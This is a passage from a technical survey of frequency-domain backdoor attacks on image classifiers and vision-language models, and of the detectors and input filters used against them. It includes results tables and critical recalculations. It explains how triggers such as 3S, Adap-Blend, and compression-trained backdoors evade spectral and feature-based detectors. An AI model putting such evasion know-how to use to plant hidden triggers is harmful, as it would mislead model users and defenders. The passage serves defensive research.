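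Tran and colleagues tested only small triggers on CIFAR-10: a single pixel, an X or an L. When they added a trigger to images of planes and labelled them as birds, the largest singular value of the bird features, which measures the variation along $v$, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. For cars labelled as cats, it rose from 1,017 to 1,884. Removing the images with the highest scores often eliminated all the poisoned ones. The same computation on the raw pixels did not separate the poisoned images, so the separation came from the network, which had learned to amplify the trigger.

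A clean-label attack weakens the premise because its poisoned images belong to the target class, so their features may differ little from those of their neighbours.

### Beatrix

Beatrix, the method of *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), looks at which features are active together. For one image, let $F_i(p)$ be the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$ in some layer. The Gram matrix has the entries

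$$G_{ij}=\sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

If two channels have activations of 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1 at four positions, then $G_{12}=0$. If both have 1, 0, 1, 0, then $G_{12}=2$, although each channel's average activation is unchanged. Beatrix estimates the normal range of such statistics from clean images and flags an image that deviates too far from it. The method relies on the trigger activating an unusual combination of features.

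The sum runs over all positions, so detection does not depend on where the trigger is. This should help detect whole-image triggers, because small changes in the activations at every position can add up to a large change in $G$. A trigger that activates the same combinations as real images of the target class would be harder to detect.

### Tests on vision-language models

In *FreqDoor*, Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026) tested Spectral Signatures, Beatrix and STRIP on models that write text about an image. Their trigger, like FIBA's, mixes some of a second picture's Fourier amplitudes into the image. A triggered image makes the model insert the attacker's words into an otherwise normal caption. The attacker poisons 40% of the training images, far more than is usual for classifiers, and trains only the component that connects the image encoder to the language model. On the Flickr8k photo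 dataset, the attack success rate was 98.4% to 99.8% across BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA.

Each detector was meant to flag 5% of clean images, and an AUC of 0.5 is again chance level.

| Model | Detector | Triggered images flagged (%) | Clean images flagged (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Spectral Signatures | 12.2 | 5.0 | 0.583 |
| BLIP-2 | Beatrix | 57.6 | 5.0 | 0.990 |
| BLIP-2 | STRIP | 60.0 | 5.0 | 0.870 |
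| InstructBLIP | Spectral Signatures | 4.4 | 5.0 | 0.485 |
| InstructBLIP | Beatrix | 21.6 | 5.0 | 0.810 |
| InstructBLIP | STRIP | 50.6 | 5.6 | 0.842 |
| LLaVA | Spectral Signatures | 7.6 | 5.0 | 0.463 |
| LLaVA | Beatrix | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.578 |
| LLaVA | STRIP | 34.4 | 53.1 | 0.433 |

Spectral Signatures did little better than chance on any of the models. Prodhan and colleagues take this as evidence that the trigger blends in with the clean features, but the lack of class labels may have contributed. In a classifier, the method compares images that share a label, such as 5,000 birds. Photographs with free-form captions have no such groups, so they vary more naturally, and this variation can hide the difference the trigger makes. The tests also included no patch trigger, so the effect of the frequency trigger cannot be separated from that of the new type of model.

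The two results for Beatrix on BLIP-2 cannot both describe the same set of images. A detector that catches 57.6% of triggered images while flagging 5% of clean ones has an AUC of at most 0.05 × 0.576 + 0.95 = 0.979, below the reported 0.990. Even so, Beatrix clearly worked much better on BLIP-2 than on LLaVA, where it flagged triggered and clean images equally often.

STRIP caught at least half of the triggered images on BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, a much better result than against FTrojan. On LLaVA it flagged more clean images than triggered ones, and the AUC of 0.433 means no choice of boundary would have made it a good detector. On Flickr8k, the ASR after a Gaussian blur was also much lower on LLaVA (8.5%) than on BLIP-2 (61.5%) or InstructBLIP (75.9%). STRIP thus failed on the model whose backdoor was most easily disrupted by blurring. This would be expected if STRIP can only detect triggers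 that survive its overlays, but three models are too few to establish the pattern.

### Traces in the image, the features and the weights

Spectral Signatures and Beatrix both depend on a trigger leaving traces inside the network, even if it is almost invisible in the image. Tajalli and colleagues tested this with ten attacks and four image datasets. They measured how much the clean and triggered versions of an image differed, and how far apart their features were just before the network's final decision. They also searched the network's weights for channels that respond strongly to the trigger or have an unusual influence on the output.

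The table gives the average rank of each attack's traces among all those tested on the same images, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest:

| Attack | Trigger | Image | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Blended picture | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Warp | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Fewer colour levels | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
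| Adap-Patch | Several patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Blended picture | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Optimised pattern | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Optimised pattern | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Patch | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack left the smallest traces in the image. On CIFAR-10, its trigger had a PSNR of 40.5 decibels, nearly as faint as FTrojan's. The silhouette score, measured in the model's features, is near 1 for two separate clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it was 0.500 for BppAttack and 0.507 for the plainly visible BadNets patch. An almost invisible trigger can therefore separate the features about as clearly as a visible patch does.

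Across all the attacks, the size of the trace in the image was almost uncorrelated with the size of the trace in the features (a rank correlation of −0.09 within each set of images). The correlation with the trace in the weights was −0.28, so attacks that were fainter in the image tended to leave slightly larger traces in the weights. The study included no attack that adds to or overwrites chosen frequency coefficients, so it is uncertain whether FTrojan or CYO would follow the same pattern.

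An attacker can also make the opposite trade. Adap-Blend uses a conspicuous blended picture but weakens the link between the trigger and the target label during training, so that the network's features for triggered images are closer to those for clean images. On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, its silhouette score was 0.149, against 0.276 for ordinary Blend, and its ASR was 87.9%, against 94.8%. At a poisoning rate of 5%, its ASR was 53.9%. Small traces may simply mean that the network did not learn the backdoor well. For example, WaNet's ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% over five training runs, and the weaker backdoors left smaller traces.

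Nearly all of these measurements require the trigger or the poisoned images, which a defender usually lacks, so a clear trace in the features does not guarantee that Spectral Signatures or Beatrix will find it. Tajalli and colleagues compared the traces with the results of ten defences, including STRIP and Spectral Signatures, after allowing for differences in ASR. Feature-based detectors did best against attacks that left large traces in the features, and pruning and repair did best against those that left large traces in the weights. No single measurement predicted the success of every defence.

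## Detecting triggered images from their spectrum

The methods in the previous section test how a model responds to an image. A defender can also look for unusual frequency coefficients in the image itself. This requires no access to the model and works on both training images and incoming ones. It relies on triggered images having spectra that are rare among clean images. This was true of many early attacks, because attackers often tried to hide their triggers from people without considering the spectrum.

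### Where the extra high frequencies come from

Zeng and colleagues compared the average DCT spectra of clean images with those of images carrying eight triggers from earlier work. They used CIFAR-10, the PubFig faces and two sets of traffic-sign photographs, GTSRB and the Chinese collection TSRD. The triggers included patches, a blended picture, a watermark and faint optimised noise. All eight left the images with more energy at high frequencies than clean images have.

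Patches have sharp edges, which put energy at frequencies where photographs have almost none. A watermark stamped across the picture adds edges unrelated to the objects beneath it. The faint noise is mostly high-frequency.

Blend is less straightforward. Zeng and colleagues attribute its excess to the overlap of two unrelated pictures, but averaging two photographs should normally reduce the energy. Take a coefficient that averages zero over clean images, as most do, with an average energy of $\sigma^2$. If the second picture has energy $t^2$ at that coefficient and the blend weight is $w$, the average energy after blending is

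$$(1-w)^2\sigma^2+w^2t^2$$

With $w=0.2$ and $t^2=\sigma^2$, this is $0.68\sigma^2$, a drop of about a third. The energy rises only if $t^2$ is more than nine times $\sigma^2$. The cartoon cat used in these tests has hard outlines and may well exceed that ratio at high frequencies, but most photographs would not, so an attacker who blends in a photograph may leave no excess energy for a detector to find.

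Another trigger was a facial feature, such as a smile, that an image generator had added to a face. Generators build a large picture by enlarging a small one in steps. One way to double the length of a row of pixels is to insert a zero after each pixel and then smooth the result. The row 1, 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a constant ½ plus an alternation between +½ and −½. That alternation is the highest-frequency wave the row can hold, and its amplitude equals the row's average brightness. Whatever part of it the smoothing doesn't remove stays in the finished picture.

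### A classifier trained on imitation triggers

Zeng and colleagues used these traces to build a detector that needs no example of the attacker's trigger. The defender makes altered copies of clean images by pasting on a white or coloured rectangle, adding random noise, drawing a shadow or blending in a faint second image. Details such as the rectangle's size and position are random. The defender then computes the DCT of every image and trains a classifier to tell the clean images from the altered ones.

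Across 20 combinations of trigger and dataset, the detector flagged an average of 98.5% of triggered images. The lowest rate was 90.50%, for the BadNets square on CIFAR-10. Half of each test set was clean, so the reported accuracies imply false positive rates of about 2.3% on CIFAR-10, 12.1% on GTSRB, and 1.4% on PubFig for five of the six triggers.

When applied to raw pixels, the same approach found only 1.38% of the BadNets images on CIFAR-10. The pixels contain the same information as the DCT coefficients, because the DCT is invertible, but the detector evidently learns to separate clean from triggered images more easily from the coefficients.

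Triggers are also easier to detect in larger images. On CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images, a linear classifier found 28.41% of the BadNets images, and Zeng and colleagues needed a network with six convolutional layers to reach 90.50%. On PubFig's 224 × 224 faces, a linear classifier was enough. They explain that a larger image has more high-frequency coefficients in which a trigger can show up.

### Moving the detector to another dataset

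A defender may have few clean images of the right kind, so Zeng and colleagues also trained the detector on one dataset and tested it on another. They then tuned it with 100 clean images from the new dataset and 100 altered copies. The false positive rates below are again calculated from their accuracies.

| Trained on | Tested on | Clean images flagged before tuning (%) | Clean images flagged after tuning (%) | Triggered images flagged before tuning (%) | Triggered images flagged after tuning (%) |
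|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 63 | 17 | 96–100 | 46–100 |
| GTSRB | TSRD | 71 | 33 | 87–100 | 87–100 |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | 76 | 25 | 86–100 | 84–100 |
| Both | TSRD | 61 | 29 | 90–100 | 90–100 |

(After tuning on GTSRB, the figures for one of the seven triggers imply a false positive rate of 9% instead of 17%.)

Before tuning, the detector still caught nearly all triggered images, but only because it flagged most images, with or without a trigger. The amount of high-frequency energy that should count as suspicious evidently depends on the photographs. Tuning raised overall accuracy on GTSRB from about 68% to between 89% and 94% for six of the seven triggers. For the seventh, Blend, the detection rate fell from 96.18% to 45.67%, and accuracy dropped slightly, to 64.49%.

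Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and note that detection of Blend did not suffer in the same way on TSRD. Another reason, based on the calculation above, is that Blend's excess is small compared with that of a hard-edged patch, so a detector that learns to classify sharper photographs as clean may start to classify Blend images as clean too.

On TSRD, the detector rejects between a quarter and a third of clean traffic signs. They describe this result as satisfactory, but it would make the detector unusable on most incoming images. It might still help someone cleaning a training set, who can spare some good images. Training on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB together gave the fewest false alarms before tuning, but after tuning, CIFAR-10 alone did slightly better.

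### Retraining on smooth triggers

Zeng and colleagues optimised a smooth trigger to leave nothing at high frequencies, so it was partly an attack on their own detector. On GTSRB the detector found 55.31% of the images carrying this trigger, compared with at least 92% for the older triggers. This is still far above the false positive rate of about 11%, so the smooth trigger did leave some trace. The trace may come from rescaling each triggered image to the valid range, which changes the image's contrast and therefore all of its frequency coefficients.

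They then tried to train the detector to recognise smooth triggers. On CIFAR-10, they first tuned it on images with a single pattern blurred with a low-pass filter. It identified images containing that pattern with 95.67% accuracy, but failed on other blurred patterns and on the optimised trigger. The detector had apparently learned that one pattern rather than what smooth triggers have in common.

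Tuning on the optimised trigger worked much better. After one pass through 20,000 images, half of them triggered, accuracy on that trigger was 82.49%, and the detector flagged an average of 89.37% of images with blurred patterns it had never seen. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to distances in the detector's final layer, where images with the optimised trigger were closer to clean images than images with any of the blurred patterns were. A boundary that separates the nearest group from the clean images may therefore also separate the farther groups, if they lie on the same side.

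This result is encouraging for defenders, but the unseen triggers were the easier cases. They were blurred patterns that had worked poorly as backdoor triggers and were farther from clean images. The experiment did not test a second optimised trigger made with a different filter, or one that an attacker had optimised against the retrained detector.

Rejecting the images that the retrained detector flagged cut the smooth trigger's attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 from 97.25% to 19.72%. This implies that the detector caught roughly 80% of triggered images and, given its accuracy, flagged about 15% of clean ones. Also using it to clean the training set lowered the ASR only slightly further, to 18.03%. If the detector missed a fifth of the 5,000 poisoned images, about 1,000 remained, or 2% of the training set, which was evidently enough to plant the backdoor.

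### Triggers that stay within natural variation

Yin and colleagues retested this kind of detector on GTSRB and on Animal10, a set of 128 × 128 photographs of ten kinds of animal. It failed to detect both their own attack, called 3S, and WaNet's warp.

| Trigger | Flagged on GTSRB (%) | Flagged on Animal10 (%) | PSNR on GTSRB (dB) | PSNR on Animal10 (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 99.08 | not given | not given |
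| ISSBA (hidden text string) | 100 | 99.16 | 19.0 | 26.6 |
| BppAttack | 98.87 | 99.44 | 24.6 | 23.3 |
| FIBA | 99.98 | 98.76 | 14.6 | 15.7 |
| WaNet | 6.11 | 4.36 | 31.2 | 29.6 |
| 3S | 1.46 | 0.98 | 32.8 | 30.8 |

On GTSRB, the detector flagged images with the 3S trigger exactly as often as clean ones, passing 98.54% of each. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the trigger's small size in the spectrum, where it occupies 1% to 5% of the coefficients in no regular arrangement. Size alone is a doubtful explanation, because FTrojan changes an even smaller share and puts energy where photographs have almost none. 3S instead moves each chosen coefficient partway towards its value in a real image of the target class, so the new value lies between two natural ones and seldom looks unusual.

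WaNet also produces images with natural-looking coefficients. Warping changes an image in every frequency band, but the warped image still has about as much energy at each frequency as any other photograph. The detector has no original to compare it with, so it finds no excess energy in any band.

FIBA's result is odd for an attack confined to low frequencies. In these tests, FIBA changed GTSRB pixels by a root mean square of about 47 grey levels, which probably pushed many of them beyond the limits for black or white. Clipping those pixels would create new edges, which add high frequencies. The detector missed the two faintest triggers in the table and caught all the stronger ones for which Yin and colleagues give a PSNR, so the results do not separate the effect of a trigger's strength from that of its spectrum.

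Although 3S escaped the spectral detector, Activation Clustering still identified its target label by checking whether the neuron activations for each label fell into two groups. Neural Cleanse also identified the label on GTSRB, but not on Animal10.

### Hiding the trigger in the compression

*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) uses differences in quality between regions of an image as a trigger. Some image encoders can use more data for chosen regions. The attacker compresses the poisoned images so that alternate squares of a checkerboard keep more fine detail, and compresses the clean images evenly. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 100% with a ResNet-18 network.

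One experiment tested whether a linear classifier could detect checkerboard triggers from the logarithms of an image's Fourier amplitudes. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's accuracy on triggered images and its accuracy on clean ones, which is 50% for guessing. When the training and test images came from the same attack, the classifier scored 86.9% on a 2 × 2 checkerboard and 71.0% on an 8 × 8 one. A classifier trained on the 8 × 8 pattern scored 60.5% on the 2 × 2 pattern.

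A detector trained on a version of FTrojan whose encoder preserves the trigger's high-frequency detail reached 58.7% on that attack. The detector trained on the 8 × 8 checkerboard reached 52.5% on it, close to guessing.

The poor transfer resembles Zeng and colleagues' result from training on a single blurred pattern. Li and colleagues caution that a stronger detector adapted to the attack might do better, and there are good reasons to expect this. Li and colleagues' images were 64 × 64, a size at which Zeng and colleagues found linear classifiers weak. Fourier amplitudes for the whole image also leave out the phases, which contain much of the information about where the detail is. In Li and colleagues' plots of separate regions, the favoured squares have noticeably stronger high frequencies than their neighbours, so a detector that compares regions within an image would have a much more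 direct clue.

### Looking for outliers without examples

A defender can look for images with unusual spectra without guessing at possible triggers. Wang and colleagues tried this on their own attack, FTrojan. They normalised the frequency coefficients and ranked the images with three standard outlier detectors: an isolation forest, which measures how quickly random splits separate an image from the rest; a variational autoencoder, a neural network that reconstructs unusual images poorly; and COPOD, which estimates how extreme each image's values are. With 5% of the images poisoned, about 5% to 6% of the top-ranked images were poisoned, so the rankings were hardly better than random.

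This happens even though FTrojan changes a coefficient that is normally close to zero, because these detectors have no information about which coefficient to check. Suppose a detector adds up the squares of 3,072 normalised coefficients, the number in a CIFAR-10 image. If the coefficients were independent and followed bell curves, clean images would have an average score of 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 78. Raising one coefficient by five standard deviations adds 25 to the average score, only a third of that spread. Among the top 5% of images, about 9% would then be poisoned. The scores of real photographs vary more, because a sharp picture has large values in many high-frequency coefficients at once, and such pictures can fill the top of the list.

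A trigger that shifts coefficient $k$ by $d_k$ standard deviations raises this score by $\sum_k d_k^2$ on average, whether it shifts one coefficient or spreads the same total over all of them.

FTrojan shifts the same coefficients in the same direction in every poisoned image, a pattern that ranking images individually does not use. If the shift is large compared with the natural spread, a histogram of one of those coefficients over the whole training set should have a small second peak. A defender could check every coefficient for such a peak without knowing the trigger. This would not work on a broadband trigger that shifts each coefficient by a tenth of a standard deviation, because the two peaks would merge.

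*LADDER* (2024), which presents another attack, proposes a simpler test. The test averages the DCT coefficients at each distance from the low-frequency corner and measures the slope of the resulting curve. Averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the slope was smallest (most negative) for clean images, as expected if triggers add high frequencies and flatten the decline. But a difference between averages does not show that the test can classify a single image, and a defender cannot average over the triggered images without knowing which they are.

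### FREAK: inspecting what the model is sensitive to

FTrojan's two waves are hard to find among thousands of coefficients, but the backdoored model has learned to respond to them. FREAK, the method in *Don't FREAK Out* (Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues, 2023), therefore looks for the frequencies that would most affect the model's prediction if they became slightly stronger. It needs the model's weights and some clean images.

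For an image $x$, let $c$ be the predicted class, $f^c(x)$ the model's score for that class and $|\mathcal F(x)|$ the Fourier amplitudes. FREAK computes the gradient

$$\nabla_{\text{FREAK}}(x)=\nabla_{|\mathcal F(x)|}\,f^{c}(x)$$

The chain rule shows what this measures. Let $G$ be the Fourier transform of the ordinary gradient with respect to the pixels, with phase $\psi$, and let $\varphi$ be the phase of the image. Treating the amplitudes as independent, the entry for frequency $k$ is

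$$|G(k)|\cos\big(\varphi(k)-\psi(k)\big)$$

The entry is large if the model responds strongly to that wave and the wave in the image is aligned with the one that raises the score. The wave's amplitude in the image does not appear directly in the formula, so FREAK can respond to a very faint trigger if the model relies on it.

FREAK keeps only the positions of the $k=5{,}000$ largest entries, marking them with ones in a map of zeros. It then sums the map within windows of size 12 to show roughly where the sensitive frequencies lie. The defender averages the maps of 32 clean images to obtain a reference. The Wasserstein distance $\gamma$ between a new image's map and this reference is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

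To decide how large a distance is suspicious, the defender computes $\gamma$ for another 128 clean images and fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Each distance gets a log-likelihood

$$LL=-\frac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{(\gamma-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of $LL$ over those clean images, FREAK flags a new image when

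$$LL>\mu_c+\alpha\sigma_c\quad\text{or}\quad LL<\mu_c-\alpha\sigma_c$$

The default is $\alpha=1$. With $z=(\gamma-\mu)/\sigma$, the average of $z^2$ over the clean images is 1, so the lower limit flags an image when $z^2$ exceeds 1 plus the standard deviation of $z^2$. If the clean distances were normally distributed, this would mean flagging images with $|z|>1.55$, or about 12% of clean images. The upper limit would never apply, because even a distance equal to the mean would not have a high enough likelihood. The false positive rates in the experiments were well below 12%, possibly because a few clean images with extreme distances widened the accepted range.

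Hammoud and colleagues tested FREAK on ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. They used 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images for the frequency attacks, which are the first three in the table.

| Attack | Triggered images flagged (%) | Clean images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CYO | 99.25 | 1.56 |
| FTrojan | 100.00 | 1.39 |
| FIBA | 90.15 | 5.31 |
| BadNets | 96.60 | 2.73 |
| SIG | 84.51 | 4.74 |
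| Blend | 9.11 | 3.91 |
| WaNet | 2.34 | 1.95 |

Hammoud and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 5% in their general set-up but 10% in their section on the frequency attacks. This discrepancy probably matters little for those three attacks, since they chose settings that gave each an ASR above 95%. They report no ASR for the other four attacks, so a weakly planted backdoor might partly explain the failure on WaNet, which needs many poisoned images.

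The two faintest frequency triggers, CYO at 49.5 decibels and FTrojan at 44.9, were the easiest to detect. CYO was easy to detect even though the attacker picks frequencies to which a clean network is already sensitive. Training on poisoned images evidently shifted the network's sensitivity enough to be detectable. FIBA, at 24.0 decibels, was harder to detect. Hammoud and colleagues explain that it alters low frequencies, which a clean network also uses.

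They attribute the good result on SIG to its high-frequency sine wave. However, SIG's wave often completes only a few cycles across the picture, which is a low frequency for a large image. It may matter more that the trigger is concentrated at one frequency than whether that frequency is high or low.

Blend is the closest of these attacks to a faint broadband trigger, and FREAK missed more than 90% of its images. FREAK can detect some broadband triggers, however, since a patch also spreads over the spectrum and FREAK found 96.60% of the BadNets images. A more likely reason for the misses is that Blend's trigger is itself a picture. A network can learn to recognise it through the same frequencies it uses for other pictures, and the map of sensitive frequencies then hardly changes.

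If so, the shape of a broadband trigger's spectrum matters more than its width. A random pattern with equal energy at all frequencies might shift the network's sensitivity towards high frequencies, where natural images vary least, and FREAK could detect this shift. A trigger whose energy falls with frequency, as it does in photographs, would be harder to detect, both for FREAK and for a classifier that relies on excess high-frequency energy. Hammoud and colleagues did not test either design or any attack built to evade FREAK.

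## Filtering and compressing the input

Input purification alters every image before classification, so the user still gets a label for images that a detector would only flag. Its simplest forms are filters, which weaken chosen frequencies, and lossy compression, which discards fine detail to save space. Both work without access to the model or a decision about which images are suspicious, but they rely on the classifier not needing the frequencies that the trigger depends on.

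### Filters as masks on the spectrum

A linear filter multiplies each frequency coefficient by a fixed number, the gain. If $X(k)$ is the image's coefficient at frequency $k=(k_1,k_2)$ and $M(k)$ is the gain there, the filtered coefficient is

$$X'(k)=M(k)\,X(k),\qquad 0\le M(k)\le 1$$

The full set of gains is called a mask. A low-pass filter has gains near 1 at low frequencies and near 0 at high ones, which blurs the picture. A high-pass filter does the reverse and leaves little except edges and noise. A band-stop filter has a gain of 0 in one chosen band and 1 elsewhere.

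The filter treats the image and the trigger alike, so a triggered image with coefficients $X+T$ becomes $MX+MT$. By Parseval's theorem, the trigger energy that remains and the image energy that is lost are

$$E_{\text{trigger}}=\sum_k M(k)^2\,T(k)^2,\qquad E_{\text{lost}}=\sum_k \big(1-M(k)\big)^2X(k)^2$$

The defender wants both sums to be small. Completely removing frequency $k$ takes $T(k)^2$ from the trigger and $X(k)^2$ from the image, so the best frequencies to remove are those where the trigger is strongest relative to the image. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot identify these frequencies and has to remove a whole band as a precaution. The second sum also understates the damage if the classifier relies on fine detail, which contains little energy.

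A narrow-band trigger is the easiest to filter out. FTrojan raises two of the 1,024 coefficients in each colour channel, so a defender who knew their positions could remove the trigger by discarding those two. CYO sets chosen Fourier coefficients to zero and then writes new values there. A band-stop filter at the same frequencies would erase the trigger without further damage to the original image, whose content at those frequencies the attack had already destroyed. Clean images would lose more, because CYO overwrites 9.77% of the frequencies when attacking a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and it chooses the ones to which the network is most sensitive.

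A low-pass filter hardly affects a smooth trigger. A high-pass filter would remove it, along with most of the picture.

How much filtering weakens a broadband trigger depends on how the trigger's energy is distributed across frequencies. The trigger in the earlier example shifts all 1,024 coefficients by a tenth of their natural standard deviation, which separates triggered from clean images by 3.2 standard deviations. Keeping only the 16 × 16 lowest frequencies reduces this separation to $\sqrt{256}/10=1.6$. Reducing it to 0.8 would require keeping only the 8 × 8 lowest, which leaves as much detail as a 64-pixel thumbnail. A trigger with equal energy at every frequency is more vulnerable to filtering. If natural variation falls as $1/f$, most of that trigger's detectability comes from high frequencies, and keeping only the 16 × 16 lowest cuts the separation to about a quarter.

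### Blurring weakens a trigger without erasing it

Most real filters have gains between 0 and 1. One common 3 × 3 Gaussian blur gives weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ to neighbouring pixels in each direction. On a 32 × 32 image with mirrored borders, its gain is

$$M(k_1,k_2)=\cos^2\frac{\pi k_1}{64}\,\cos^2\frac{\pi k_2}{64}$$

The blur keeps 0.93 of the amplitude at the low frequency (4, 4), 0.30 at (15, 15) and almost none at (31, 31). It removes FTrojan's high-frequency wave but only reduces the shift in the middle frequency from 30 to 9. Wang and colleagues chose the trigger's magnitude partly to withstand Gaussian filters.

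A gain above zero shrinks the trigger and the natural variation at that frequency by the same factor, so the ratio between them, which determines how well an ideal detector could recognise the trigger, does not change. A network that trains on blurred images can therefore still learn the trigger, unless it becomes so faint that rounding to whole grey levels destroys it. If the defender blurs only the incoming images, the network has learned to respond to the trigger at full strength, and the blurred trigger may be too weak to activate the backdoor.

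### FTrojan's filter experiment

Wang and colleagues tested three types of filter against FTrojan by applying them to the training data. They do not mention filtering the test images.

Besides Gaussian blurs, they used the Wiener filter, which adapts to the picture. In a small window around each pixel $x$, it measures the mean $\mu$ and the variance $s^2$, and then outputs

$$\mu+\frac{\max(0,\,s^2-\nu^2)}{s^2}\,(x-\mu)$$

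where $\nu^2$ is the assumed variance of the noise. In a flat area, where $s^2$ is small, the output is close to the local mean. Near an edge, where $s^2$ is large, the pixel hardly changes. The third filter, BM3D, stacks similar patches from different parts of the image, transforms the stack and suppresses the weak coefficients, so detail that recurs in several patches tends to survive. Its setting $\sigma$ is the assumed noise level.

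| Filter | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 ASR (%) | GTSRB clean accuracy (%) | GTSRB ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.05 | 99.97 | 96.63 | 99.25 |
| Gaussian, 3 × 3 | 69.72 | 26.38 | 90.81 | 8.45 |
| Gaussian, 5 × 5 | 53.21 | 19.48 | 89.20 | 6.40 |
| Wiener, 3 × 3 | 70.24 | 9.16 | 92.87 | 3.54 |
| Wiener, 5 × 5 | 61.04 | 5.84 | 89.79 | 3.08 |
| BM3D, σ = 0.5 | 82.34 | 15.84 | 92.31 | 4.42 |
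| BM3D, σ = 1.0 | 81.40 | 19.33 | 91.53 | 10.82 |

Every filter greatly reduced the attack success rate (ASR). Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower than that of a clean, unfiltered network by 17.40 percentage points with the smallest Gaussian filter, 16.88 with the smallest Wiener filter and 4.78 with the weaker BM3D setting. The attack itself caused about one point of each drop.

Some of the remaining ASR comes from ordinary misclassification. A network with 70% clean accuracy mislabels 30% of clean images, and if those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 3% of images receive the target label without any trigger. The 5.84% ASR after the larger Wiener filter is not far above that level, but the 26.38% after the smallest Gaussian filter shows that the network learned the backdoor to some extent.

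Wang and colleagues' own BM3D results weaken their conclusion that defenders face "a fundamental accuracy-robustness trade-off". On CIFAR-10, the weaker BM3D setting gave a lower ASR and a much higher clean accuracy than either Gaussian filter, so a given reduction in ASR does not require a fixed loss of accuracy. The stronger BM3D setting did worse on both measures, which suggests that the best setting may be weaker still, or that chance differences between training runs affected the results. A trade-off remains between BM3D and the Wiener filter, which lowered ASR further but also reduced accuracy more, though testing three general-purpose filters cannot rule out the existence of a better one.

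Some of the large accuracy loss may also come from a mismatch in the set-up, if the networks were trained on smoothed images and then tested on sharp ones. A defender could avoid this mismatch by filtering both the training and test images.

### JPEG as coarse rounding

JPEG compression splits an image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, cuts each into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applies a DCT to every block. It then rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size $q(k)$:

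$$X'(k)=q(k)\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{X(k)}{q(k)}\right)$$

JPEG's quantization steps are larger for high frequencies and for colour, because people notice errors there less, and they grow as the quality setting falls. A coefficient smaller than half its step becomes zero. JPEG's effect on a trigger therefore depends on the trigger's strength as well as its frequency, whereas a linear filter weakens strong and faint triggers at a given frequency by the same proportion.

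FTrojan is especially vulnerable to this rounding because its trigger is in the colour channels, where changes are hard to see but easy for JPEG to remove. Shifting one coefficient of a 32 × 32 channel by 30 adds an energy of 900, or about 56 for each of the sixteen blocks, so no coefficient in a typical block moves by more than about 7.5. At a quality of 75, the standard step for fine colour detail is 50, so rounding sets anything below 25 to zero.

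Hammoud and Ghanem propose JPEG compression and an autoencoder as defences against frequency triggers. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They report that JPEG compression at a level of 20% reduced CYO's attack success rate to almost zero, and that an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 disabled the backdoor almost completely.

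They also tried both defences on other attacks, using a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. For FTrojan, their table lists an ASR of 82.05% after JPEG and a clean accuracy of 0% after the autoencoder. These two entries were probably swapped, because both defences could break FTrojan and CYO according to the caption, and even random guessing would give a clean accuracy of about 10%. The entries for CYO have the same problem. If the entries are swapped back, both defences cut the ASR of both attacks to 0%. JPEG lowered clean accuracy from 92.84% to 85.05% for the FTrojan model and from 94.38% to 86.91% for the CYO model, and the autoencoder lowered it to between 82% and 83% for both.

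FIBA, which alters low-frequency amplitudes, was much more resistant to both defences. Its attack success rate fell from 96.54% to 92.85% after JPEG compression and to 71.43% after the autoencoder, while clean accuracy fell by about ten points, to 83.80% and 82.33% respectively.

### Training the backdoor on compressed images

An attacker who expects compression can prepare for it. Hammoud and Ghanem trained networks on triggered images that they had already compressed or passed through the autoencoder, which in effect plants several versions of the backdoor. The attack success rate then stayed above 80% even beyond a compression level of 25%, where clean accuracy had fallen by 10%. Compressing the images further would reduce accuracy even more.

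The backdoor also kept working on uncompressed images. At a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 96.48% after training with JPEG versions and 93.63% with autoencoder versions, compared with 99.44% without augmentation. Clean accuracy stayed at about 94%.

Augmentation works less well when the attacker can poison only a few images. At a poisoning rate of 0.2% and without any defence, the ordinary attack had an ASR of 72.31%. The ASR was 18.02% with JPEG versions, 22.86% with autoencoder versions and 3.08% with both, apparently because the network had too few examples of each version to learn from. At a rate of 3%, all the variants reached at least 98%.

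If JPEG compression rounds every trace of a trigger to zero, a compressed triggered image is identical to a compressed clean one, and no augmentation can train a network to tell them apart. Augmentation worked for CYO's trigger, so compression must have left a trace that was too weak to activate the original backdoor but strong enough for a network to learn.

### A trigger at the scale of single pixels

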